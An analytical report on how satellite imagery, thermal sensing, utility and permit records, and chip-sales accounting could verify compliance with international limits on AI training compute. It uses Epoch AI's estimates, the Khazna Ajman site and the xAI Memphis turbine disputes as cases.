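The worst error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. It mistook the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned they were air-cooled condensers. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*, Fairwater circulates liquid in a sealed loop and uses 172 fans, each 20 feet wide, to cool large metal fins along the outside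 of the building. A fan that only moves air past fins removes much less heat than a similar fan on a tower that evaporates water.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the building 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken result. Epoch AI bases the figure on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and data about chips, and doesn't list the cooling model among its sources. *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), from SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, lists only 114 megawatts for what appears to be the same facility. SynMax doesn't say exactly what its figure measures, so the two may not be directly comparable.

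Epoch AI's best protection against such mistakes is to compare several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, it had six sources on power capacity, including direct reports and its own calculations from chips and cooling equipment, which gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building. It chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent. Across the site's eight buildings, the difference between 147 and 190 is about 340 megawatts, more than the IT power of Google's Omaha site.

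Sources that agree may also share an origin. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 megawatts. Epoch AI notes that the site's developer, Crusoe, had earlier reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, which is exactly one-sixth of Oracle's total. The match suggests that the two companies use the same figure, but it doesn't show whether counting chillers would have given the right answer.

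### Checking construction claims

Images are more reliable for dating construction because analysts only need to see whether a wall or roof is there. FAS tested this on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that was being built by Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa.

Khazna said on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark strip that a sharper image later showed to be a road under construction. In a press release of April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows large stretches of bare ground where the builders had not yet laid the foundations. That image is 18 days older than the press release, so it is not conclusive on its own, but later images leave very little doubt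 that the structures were not complete in April. Builders were still working on the foundations in late May and June, and some of the foundations at the eastern end were still exposed on August 22.

FAS concludes that the announcement was optimistic, or that Khazna timed it to make construction look further along than it was. FAS also says the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". A treaty that required owners to declare a site at a certain stage of construction would face the same problem, so it would need to define that stage by something visible from above, such as a finished roof.

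The opening date slipped too. In October 2024, Khazna promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months. By April 2025, it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. The second announcement was enough to reveal the delay, but the satellite images independently showed that the new date was more realistic. FAS chose Ajman partly because many images of it were available, so the case can't show how often companies exaggerate their progress.

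Satellite images show when a building's exterior is finished more clearly than when the building starts operating. To estimate the start of operations at Abilene, Epoch AI also looked at the vehicles parked nearby. In September 2025, neat rows of cars stood beside the first building, while the second still had trucks and construction equipment around it. In March 2026, the third and fourth buildings looked complete but had fewer cars nearby. Oracle said on April 22 that 200 megawatts were in operation at the site, roughly the capacity of the first two buildings, so Epoch AI dated the opening of the other two to late May. An estimate based only on the exteriors would have been about two months too early.

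Epoch AI had even less evidence for the last two buildings. Its latest high-resolution image, from July 2026, shows them with roofs but still under construction. Oracle had given no opening date for them. Epoch AI lists both as running from November 1 because the eighth building looked in March much as the third had seven months before its own estimated opening. A quarter of the 824 megawatts that Epoch AI lists as Abilene's current IT power therefore depends on the assumption that builders kept to the same pace.

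### What optical images leave unknown

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing and policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. By FAS's summary, they argue that it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site holds, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS replies that analysts can still use images to verify visible equipment and construction progress, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

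Heim and Pilz are right about the type of chip, which Epoch AI has to infer from other data. They are also right about power use, if that means the electricity a site draws on a given day. But Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about estimating how much power a site could draw. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is too rough for a legal ruling, but it can distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 500-megawatt one.

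FAS offers two other ways to estimate what is inside. Images taken before the roof goes on may show the floor layout, from which analysts might work out the number of rows of racks. FAS suggests this but does not try it. The other way is to compare substations. At Colossus, one substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had labeled as 150 megawatts, so FAS inferred the same capacity. The utility's figures support this estimate, but the utility had published them months before the image FAS used was taken, so this was not a blind test.

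The method does not work on some buildings. The standard Amazon Web Services data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Water-cooled chillers are also usually indoors. Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as chips are packed closer together and give off more heat.

Images also can't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative and calls OpenAI and Microsoft only "likely" users of Fairwater.

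Optical images also can't show whether the chips are running, let alone whether a training run is under way. A finished site changes little from month to month, and FAS observes that parked cars indicate only that staff are probably there.

### What thermal satellites may add

Thermal images record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they might show when a site is running. The free ones are coarse. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities, describes US Landsat satellite images with 100-meter pixels, taken every 16 days and accurate to about 3 degrees Celsius. Each pixel covers a hectare, so it can blend a row of chillers with the roof and parking lot beside it.

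The British company SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite takes thermal images with pixels 3.5 meters wide, so about 800 of them fit inside one Landsat pixel. It began commercial operations on June 29, 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). At this resolution, analysts could probably tell a warm bank of coolers from a cold one, though they still couldn't count small fans.

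SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which is addressed to investors, says that heat can reveal when a site goes live, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. The company also says its images show which substation units and coolers are under load. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, an earlier satellite whose camera later failed. The example is relevant because bitcoin mines also turn large amounts of electricity into heat, but it doesn't show how well the method works on an AI data center with a different cooling system. SatVu also promises continuous monitoring regardless of weather, but a single satellite can photograph a site only when it passes overhead, and thick cloud blocks infrared light.

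Measuring how much heat a site gives off is harder than seeing that a cooler is warm. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that satellites measuring sea surface temperature correct for water vapor in the air by comparing two infrared channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers. HotSat-2 lacks those channels because it works at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Water vapor also affects images of land, so HotSat-2 may be better at comparing equipment within one image than at measuring a site's heat output in megawatts.

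A drone flight over the Fairwater AI data center on August 20, 2026, provided a more direct test. SynMax found that parts of the cooling array serving one hall were warm while others were near air temperature, and concluded that the hall was running at partial load. An industry database still listed it as under construction. Because the flight took place near midday, when sunlight also warms roofs and idle machinery, SynMax relied on differences that the sun wouldn't produce, such as warm coils next to cooler fans.

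The neighboring hall gave no strong heat signal, although Microsoft had said it was operating. SynMax attributes this to the hall's cooling units, which are on the sides of the building and expose little surface to an overhead sensor. An inspector could therefore have wrongly concluded from the lack of a strong signal that the hall was idle. Warm coils are better evidence because they show that equipment is drawing power.

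SynMax could use a drone because Fairwater is in an open country. Koopmanschap and Barten note that drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimeters across and view a building from the side, but that flying them over another state requires its cooperation or a covert operation. Satellites require neither, so outside analysts studying a site in an uncooperative state would have to work mainly with coarser satellite images.

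## Finding undeclared data centers

Finding an undeclared data center may require searching a whole country without knowing whether there is anything to find, whereas an analyst measuring a known data center starts with its coordinates. A treaty needs both kinds of work, because even a perfect count of the chips at declared sites would not show how many chips are elsewhere.

### Searching without an address

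Epoch AI finds most data centers through leads in company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its analysts then looked through satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. It finds others by chance, as when its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

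The news report narrowed the search to one county of about 1,900 square kilometers. China is roughly 5,000 times as large, at about 9.6 million square kilometers. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price FAS gives for commercial images, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, and the images would soon be out of date. Analysts could save money by starting with free Sentinel-2 images and buying sharper ones only for promising sites. But a building for 10,000 H100 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and would fill about 20 Sentinel-2 pixels, too few to distinguish it from any other large shed.

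Clouds are also a bigger problem for a search. An analyst watching one site can wait for a clear day, but a search needs a clear view of every place where a site might be, including regions that are cloudy for much of the year. Radar satellites can image the ground through clouds and at night, but FAS says researchers still need to assess how useful radar and certain other sensors are for tracking data centers.

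Sources disagree about how much a sharp satellite image would help. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and warns that even the largest ones may look too generic to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts. Their evidence is a program that recognized data centers at locations researchers already knew, which is easier than finding unknown ones across a country. FAS's caution therefore seems right for a nationwide search. The task is much more manageable when a lead narrows the area to a county, as in Mississippi.

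### What coverage figures measure

A coverage estimate is the computing capacity of the sites in a catalog divided by the total capacity that exists. When Epoch AI opened its catalog in November 2025, the catalog covered 13 sites in the United States with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million worldwide over the previous several years, so Epoch AI put its coverage at about 15 percent. By November 6, 2026, its estimate had risen to 45 percent of deployed capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the first is a share of delivered chips, some of which are not yet installed.

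Nobody has a full list of the world's data centers, so total computing capacity has to be estimated from chip sales. Uncertainty in that estimate makes a large difference to how much capacity a catalog of known sites appears to miss. Suppose the catalog's sites add up to 9 million H100-equivalents. If that is 45 percent of the total, another 11 million are elsewhere. If the share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 percent, the number elsewhere could be anywhere from about 2.5 million to 21 million.

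Most of this missing capacity may be in data centers that no one has tried to hide. Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, prioritizes the largest sites, and covers the United States better than other countries. It also says that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. Few of the sites it has found were secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* uses xAI's Colossus 2 as one of its main examples, although Elon Musk had posted about that site. Epoch AI's catalog had grown to 99 sites by the end of November 2026, which means it had simply not yet added many of the sites that were missing a year earlier.

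Higher coverage wouldn't rule out a secret site either. If a state made chips that never appeared in the sales estimates, both the catalog and the total would omit them, and coverage could still reach 100 percent. A treaty authority could learn more by comparing the catalog with the list of declared sites. It would have reason to ask about any large site in the catalog but not on the list, even if the owner had never tried to hide it. Tracing chips from factory to owner is another way to look for the missing capacity.

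### How much power a hidden cluster would need

The size of a site determines how much there is to see from outside. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts. Multiplying by 1.74, the factor Epoch AI derives from a newer Nvidia server to allow for the other equipment, gives

100,000 × 700 W × 1.74 ≈ 122 MW

of IT power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* allows more for servers and network switches and arrives at about 150 megawatts. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need 170 to 210 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 170,000 American homes.

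A site could exceed a cap of a few dozen chips while using little power or space. A site with 32 H100s, twice what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, would need 39 to 48 kilowatts of IT power, about as much as 40 to 50 homes use on average. Its chips would fill less than half of one modern Nvidia rack.

The table repeats the calculation for several cluster sizes. It also shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations (the draft treaty's threshold for a banned training run) and 10<sup>27</sup> operations (the limit in two other proposals). The times assume that the chips run at a third of their peak 8-bit speed.

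| H100 chips | IT power | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 122–150 MW | 4 hours | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 12–15 MW | 42 hours | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2–1.5 MW | 18 days | 48 years |
| 100 | 122–150 kW | 6 months | 480 years |
| 32 | 39–48 kW | 18 months | 1,500 years |

Outside observation becomes much less informative around the second row. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use a round figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, attribute this to cooling towers, which make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. An array of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore suspicious. A single tower is a weaker clue, because the country has nearly six million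 commercial buildings, and well over 100,000 of the smaller ones have towers.

A 1,000-chip site would probably use air-cooled chillers, and 3 percent of US commercial buildings have central chillers of some kind. A 100-chip site's cooling equipment resembles the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of commercial buildings. Sharper images don't remove this ambiguity, because the equipment itself is similar.

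The two columns of times show that open-source monitoring is much more useful under a higher compute limit. If the limit is 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a cluster small enough to escape notice would need about five years to exceed it. If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, the same cluster could exceed it in a weekend, and a site with 100 chips could do so in six months while leaving almost no trace visible from outside.

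### Why lower limits are harder to enforce

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: monitoring the chips at known sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the agreement's limit falls, finding undeclared chips is the first task to become infeasible. Inspectors can monitor a known chip individually whether its cluster has 100,000 chips or 100. But a lower limit requires them to search for smaller clusters, which are less distinctive and could be in more buildings.

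The proposals they compare set very different limits. Two of them, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), restrict computing speed as well as the size of training runs. *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit speeds above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. That is the speed of about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit rate, which would need at least 60 megawatts of IT power and have plenty of visible cooling equipment. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit speeds above 10<sup>19</sup>, or about 5,000 chips, and require a license above 10<sup>17</sup>, or about 50. Satellite images could help enforce the 50,000-chip limit. They might occasionally catch a site just over the 5,000-chip limit, but would be almost useless for enforcing the 50-chip licensing threshold.

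A computing limit that is easy to check at first may become harder to check over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement would have to lower its limits to keep covering those capabilities. They do not estimate how fast the required computing would fall. If it halved every year, a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 10,000 in a little over three years.

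More efficient chips make undeclared data centers harder to find, because satellites can detect cooling equipment but not computing. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 845 watts each. At that efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 84 megawatts, compared with 122 to 150 megawatts for actual H100s. If future chips did ten times as much computing per watt as an H100, a 10-megawatt site, barely large enough for satellites to detect, could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement that set a fixed limit in H100-equivalents would therefore get harder to check as chips became more efficient.

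The 10-megawatt boundary could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a more thorough search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

### Automated image search

A computer program could examine far more satellite images than a team of analysts. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposed using one, noting that researchers had already applied machine learning to satellite images to look for nuclear activity. The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a test of such a program, a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

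This is encouraging for large sites, but a perfect score means less when the sample is small. A program that finds all 30 large data centers in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10 percent. Four misses are also too few to locate the boundary precisely, particularly since none of those sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, and a search depends heavily on that false-alarm rate. Suppose a country has one million industrial and commercial buildings and 20 undeclared data centers. A program that found all 20 but also flagged 1 percent of the other buildings would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one in 500 flagged buildings would be an undeclared data center. Analysts might manage to check 10,000 sharp images by eye, but inspectors could never visit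 that many buildings. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would leave about 1,000 buildings to check, which is a much more realistic start.

FAS describes automated detection as still mainly conceptual, because it would need a large set of training images and a model that could distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's program has taken the idea somewhat further, but its high score on known sites doesn't show that it can find new ones. Differences between countries could also reduce its accuracy. For instance, a program that had learned to look for open-air substations could do worse in China, where substations are often indoors.

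### Electricity records

Data centers use large amounts of electricity day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. Utility records might therefore reveal a data center that looks ordinary from above. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

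Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023. This is probably too low because their data missed many Chinese sites. A treaty authority could work through a list of that length, especially after crossing off the declared sites. For data centers above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is between 10,000 and 30,000. Millions of shops, cold stores and other businesses use similar amounts of power, so a site with 100 chips wouldn't stand out.

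Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. If a search of images and a search of power records each wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings, and their errors were independent, only about 100 buildings would appear on both lists. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, which seems too optimistic because a factory that needs a lot of cooling usually also draws a lot of power, so both searches are likely to flag it wrongly. If 30 percent of the 10,000 buildings wrongly flagged in images also had suspicious power use, 3,000 would appear on both lists.

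The assessment of power monitoring is based on typical loads, not a field test that measured hits and false alarms. The method also requires utilities to cooperate, and their records don't include power that a site generates for itself.

### Heat

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for detecting concealed data centers, because chips give off a lot of heat. Based on later evidence, it looks less promising as a way to search for them, since the free thermal images are coarse and even the HotSat-2 satellite cannot see through clouds.

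Sunlight also makes it harder to identify data centers by their heat. The data center Khazna is building in Ajman has a planned capacity of 100 megawatts and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. Strong midday sun delivers about one kilowatt per square meter, so the site would receive roughly as much energy from the sun as its computers would use at full power. Night images reduce this problem, but analysts still can't tell from them whether the heat comes from AI chips, a bitcoin mine or a furnace.

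A building that looks cold in thermal images may still be in use, as the second hall in SynMax's drone survey of Fairwater apparently was. Someone scanning a region for warm roofs would probably have missed it. Thermal images are therefore better for checking a suspicious building than for finding one.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions as tools for confirmation, because someone has to place them close to the suspected site. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public reports to be most useful alongside inspections, which could establish what is inside a building that outsiders have flagged.

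### Sites with fewer outside signs

Some sites would be harder to find with any of these methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that underwater data centers are a relatively unlikely way to evade an agreement and that underground sites are a more plausible risk. According to the paper, monitors would be more likely to notice an underwater data center during construction or maintenance than from its heat. On dispersed sites, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods requiring less communication between chips would make any given limit harder to enforce.

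## Permits, utility records and local observers

A data center that looks like a warehouse from above may be much easier to identify from county records. In the United States, the owner of a large data center usually needs approvals from several local and state agencies, and the public can read many of the files from those approvals. Neighbors can also see or hear equipment that isn't in the files.

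### What the documents reveal

| Document | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Number, size and fuel of gas turbines and backup generators | How many are on site or running |
| Building permit or zoning case | Location, floor area, number of buildings | What equipment goes inside |
| Grid-connection request | Power wanted, and by what date | Power actually drawn |
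| Tax agreement | Promised investment and jobs | Whether the company keeps its promises |
| Property record | Legal owner of the land | The company behind that owner |

Access to these files is uneven. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, which lists the records behind one public tracker, names only two US states, California and Virginia, as sources of permits. The tracker uses Epoch AI's catalog as its baseline, so a site that appears in both may have only one original source.

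Documents filed before construction describe plans that can change. *Who's Building That Data Center?* (Bartz, 2026) describes a public map of over 2,100 US data centers that includes both finished sites and proposals. In Memphis, a legal group used the Freedom of Information Act to get documents that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sent to the Environmental Protection Agency in March 2025. The documents showed that xAI was considering 40 to 90 gas turbines, totaling 1.56 gigawatts, for its second site in the city, according to E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis*. The company later put its main power plant about a mile from that site, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator.

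Utilities can disclose how much power a site currently receives, but they don't always do so. The Memphis utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was getting 150 megawatts at its first site and had asked for 150 more. When the Tennessee Valley Authority connected the second site, Colossus 2, to its grid in late 2026, Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt. The authority did not confirm that figure or say how much power was immediately available, according to Skidmore (2026), *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*.

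### The Memphis turbines

xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024. Residents soon noticed gas turbines there, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline from the nonprofit legal group (SELC) that took up their case. On August 1, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's air permits, and the department found none. Nine days later, Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported the county's position that temporary turbines didn't need any.

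In a letter to the department that month, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024) counted nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts. It argued that the four largest needed a permit even if they were temporary, and suspected the smaller ones did too. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) then arranged a flight over the site with SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots. The photographs, one of which FAS dates to March 31, showed 35 turbines. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* put their total capacity at 422 megawatts, about the same as a nearby gas power plant. According to SELC, the mayor of Memphis responded that only 15 of the 35 were running. SELC took thermal images later in April and found more than 30 turbines running.

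The turbine count is a poor guide to how much power the computers used. Adding 422 megawatts of turbines to the 150 megawatts from the grid gives 572 megawatts, nearly twice the 300 that FAS cites as the site's expected capacity. Some of the turbines may have been spares or may have been running well below full power.

In June, the NAACP, a civil rights organization represented by SELC, gave notice that it intended to sue. xAI replied that the turbines were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws" (Semafor, *NAACP plans to sue Musk’s AI company over Memphis facility pollution*, 2025). Officials had cited an exemption for up to 364 days. An SELC lawyer told reporters that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025).

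The county granted the permit for 15 turbines on July 2. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). By October 19, FAS could see only 12 and concluded that xAI was keeping to its permit. The later image supports that conclusion for the number of turbines, but the permit also requires pollution-control equipment, and analysts can't measure exhaust by counting turbines.

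FAS overstates the case when it calls xAI's original 35 turbines a clear violation of the company's permits. It says xAI was offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024, but Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that the company first applied the following winter. In April 2025, xAI had no permit for the turbines to violate, and the county had said it didn't need one.

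The effect of the photographs is also hard to judge. SELC says xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the notice of the lawsuit. But the company had always described them as temporary, and by then it was getting more power from the grid. The flight did establish the number of turbines, which the company and local officials had left unclear for months.

### Whether the turbines needed permits

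The Clean Air Act generally requires a permit before anyone builds a large stationary source of pollution, such as a power plant, but it regulates movable engines separately. The dispute was therefore about whether a gas turbine that stays in one place for less than a year counts as a movable engine.

The county's air pollution board heard SELC's appeal in December 2025. The health department's lawyer said the EPA had told the department that temporary turbines didn't need permits, and xAI's lawyer called the law "clear as mud", according to the Tri-State Defender. The board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal. SELC says the board dismissed it as moot, which left the legality of the temporary turbines undecided.

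A month later, the EPA revised its turbine rules. It wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as "stationary sources", which NAACP (2026) takes as confirmation that xAI had needed permits all along. In a fact sheet on the rules, EPA (2026) describes a new category of "stationary temporary" turbines, which can stay in place for up to 24 months. But the agency left room for a later exemption. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that portable turbines could qualify as movable engines once the EPA adopts emissions standards for them. The rules therefore support SELC's reading of the law as it stood, but they aren't a ruling on the Memphis site.

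### From Memphis to Southaven

The dispute started again across the state line in November 2025, when people in Southaven, Mississippi, complained about noise from the site of a former power plant, where xAI was running turbines to power Colossus 2. SELC says the complaints were the first public sign of the turbines. The state's environmental regulator had known about them since at least July, when it told the company that it considered trailer-mounted turbines "mobile" and "temporary", and so exempt from air permits.

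The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed 27 turbines between August and December. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a much higher number, based on regulators' emails. State regulators counted 69 that month, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The figure of 27 may have been right for December, since the company kept adding turbines. Black fabric covers the fence around the site, so passers-by could hear the turbines but would have struggled to count them.

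The regulator had issued a permit for 41 turbines in March, but it was for a permanent plant that xAI had not finished. The 69 turbines were all temporary and the permit did not cover them, so subtracting 41 from 69 does not give the number that were unpermitted.

The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it. On October 30, she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan, which removed one of the company's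 main defenses. She had not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut down.

The temporary turbines may be gone before the case ends. In July, the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 by 2027 (Nguyen 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The regulator upheld its own permit for the 41 permanent turbines in November.

### Project Matador and Amazon in West Texas

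Local residents brought the Memphis turbines to light, but companies now also search permits and images on behalf of paying customers. Cleanview, which sells a data center tracker, describes two cases from 2026.

The first is Project Matador, a data center campus planned by the Texas company Fermi America. In April, Fermi claimed on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction. Cleanview compared satellite images from successive months and found that none of the data center buildings had started going up and that the site wasn't visibly changing. This is strong evidence that the campus was far from finished, but it doesn't quite disprove Fermi's claim, because a "first stage" could mean preparing the ground.

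In the second case, Cleanview linked Amazon to a planned 7.65-gigawatt gas power plant in West Texas, which would supply a data center campus. Cleanview says it made the connection in a few hours, thanks to years of work on its database, and that Amazon later confirmed everything Cleanview had published. Amazon's confirmation would establish who was behind the plan, but not how much of the plant Amazon will build.

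Cleanview uses both stories to advertise its tracker, so it has a reason to pick examples where the tracker succeeded. It doesn't say how often it links a project to the wrong company or how many projects it misses.

### Company names, secrecy agreements and exempt records

Developers often apply for permits through companies with unfamiliar names. The xAI affiliate that bought the Southaven site is called MZX Tech. The applicant for a water recycling plant at Colossus 1 was CTC Property LLC, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025). Someone searching for "xAI" in a list of applicants would miss both. Using a separate company for each site is normal business practice, and researchers can often identify the parent from a shared address or a court filing.

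Non-disclosure agreements can keep a developer's name from the public while officials negotiate. In Pima County, Arizona, officials signed one covering a data center known as Project Blue, which kept residents from learning the name of the company behind it for much of the planning process. In July 2025, the news site *Arizona Luminaria* identified the company as Amazon Web Services from a 2023 county memo, a public record that predated the agreement.

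Public-records laws also exempt some information, including trade secrets. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, relied on the trade-secret exemption to withhold figures on Google's water use, and in 2021 it sued the *Oregonian* newspaper to avoid releasing them. The city released the figures the following year under a settlement. They showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water.

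This kind of secrecy makes a data center's owner harder to identify than its location. That would matter under a compute cap, because a party's total depends on which sites belong to it. An observer who found every building but attributed some to the wrong owner could miss a breach or accuse a company that had stayed within its limit.

### Environmental duties and limits on AI

Permits and photographs are good evidence of whether a company is meeting its environmental and planning duties. An air permit sets a public limit on machines that stand outdoors, so anyone with a recent image can compare it with the permit. A local regulator can act on a violation, and if it doesn't, residents can sue under the Clean Air Act. Even so, the Memphis dispute went on for more than two years, mainly because the parties disagreed about the law rather than the number of turbines.

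A limit on AI development is harder to check in this way, because air permits don't cover chips or what they compute. A company could keep to its 15 turbines while carrying out a forbidden training run, or run 20 extra turbines without breaking any AI agreement. Permits can still help check a compute cap indirectly, since they list equipment that analysts can compare with estimates from cooling units. They could also give inspectors a reason to visit an undeclared site.

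All of this depends on open local government. SELC needed records laws, public hearings, a lawful flight and a court willing to hear its case against the federal government's wishes. A government that wanted to hide a data center could classify its permits or exempt the site from needing any. China has no comparable public records, so a treaty that relied on local records would expose far more about American data centers than about Chinese ones.

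## Tracing chip sales and smuggling

Chip sales also leave records. A few companies design most of the world's AI chips and report their sales to investors, carriers record shipments, and some buyers end up in court. In principle, analysts could use these records to estimate how many chips a country has without seeing inside any building.

### Accounting by subtraction

The simplest method is to start with all the chips that exist and remove the ones that analysts can account for:

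unexplained chips = chips produced − chips located or lawfully sold

The remainder may include smuggled chips, but it also includes chips that are in warehouses, in transit, broken, or installed in data centers that no one has cataloged.

A small percentage error in the number of chips sold or accounted for can exceed the difference between them. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Suppose analysts could account for 19.3 million of them, leaving a remainder of 700,000. If the sales figure could be wrong by 5 percent, the true total is between 19 and 21 million, and the remainder is between −300,000 and 1.7 million. To know the remainder to within 100,000, analysts would need a sales total accurate to half a percent. They would also need to locate nearly every chip, but Epoch AI's catalog covers less than half of the world's capacity.

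Subtraction works better for a single company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A 5 percent error in the import figure would change the 50,000-chip gap by only about 7,000. But the gap doesn't show where the missing chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have moved to China, assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went there.

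### When each chip was legal

An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center isn't proof of smuggling, because the US rules have changed several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | The United States restricts Nvidia's best chips, including the A100. Nvidia makes the A800 and H800 for China. |
| October 2023 | The United States restricts the A800 and H800. Nvidia develops the slower H20 for China. |
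| April 2025 | The United States requires a license for the H20. |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, but China then limits imports. |
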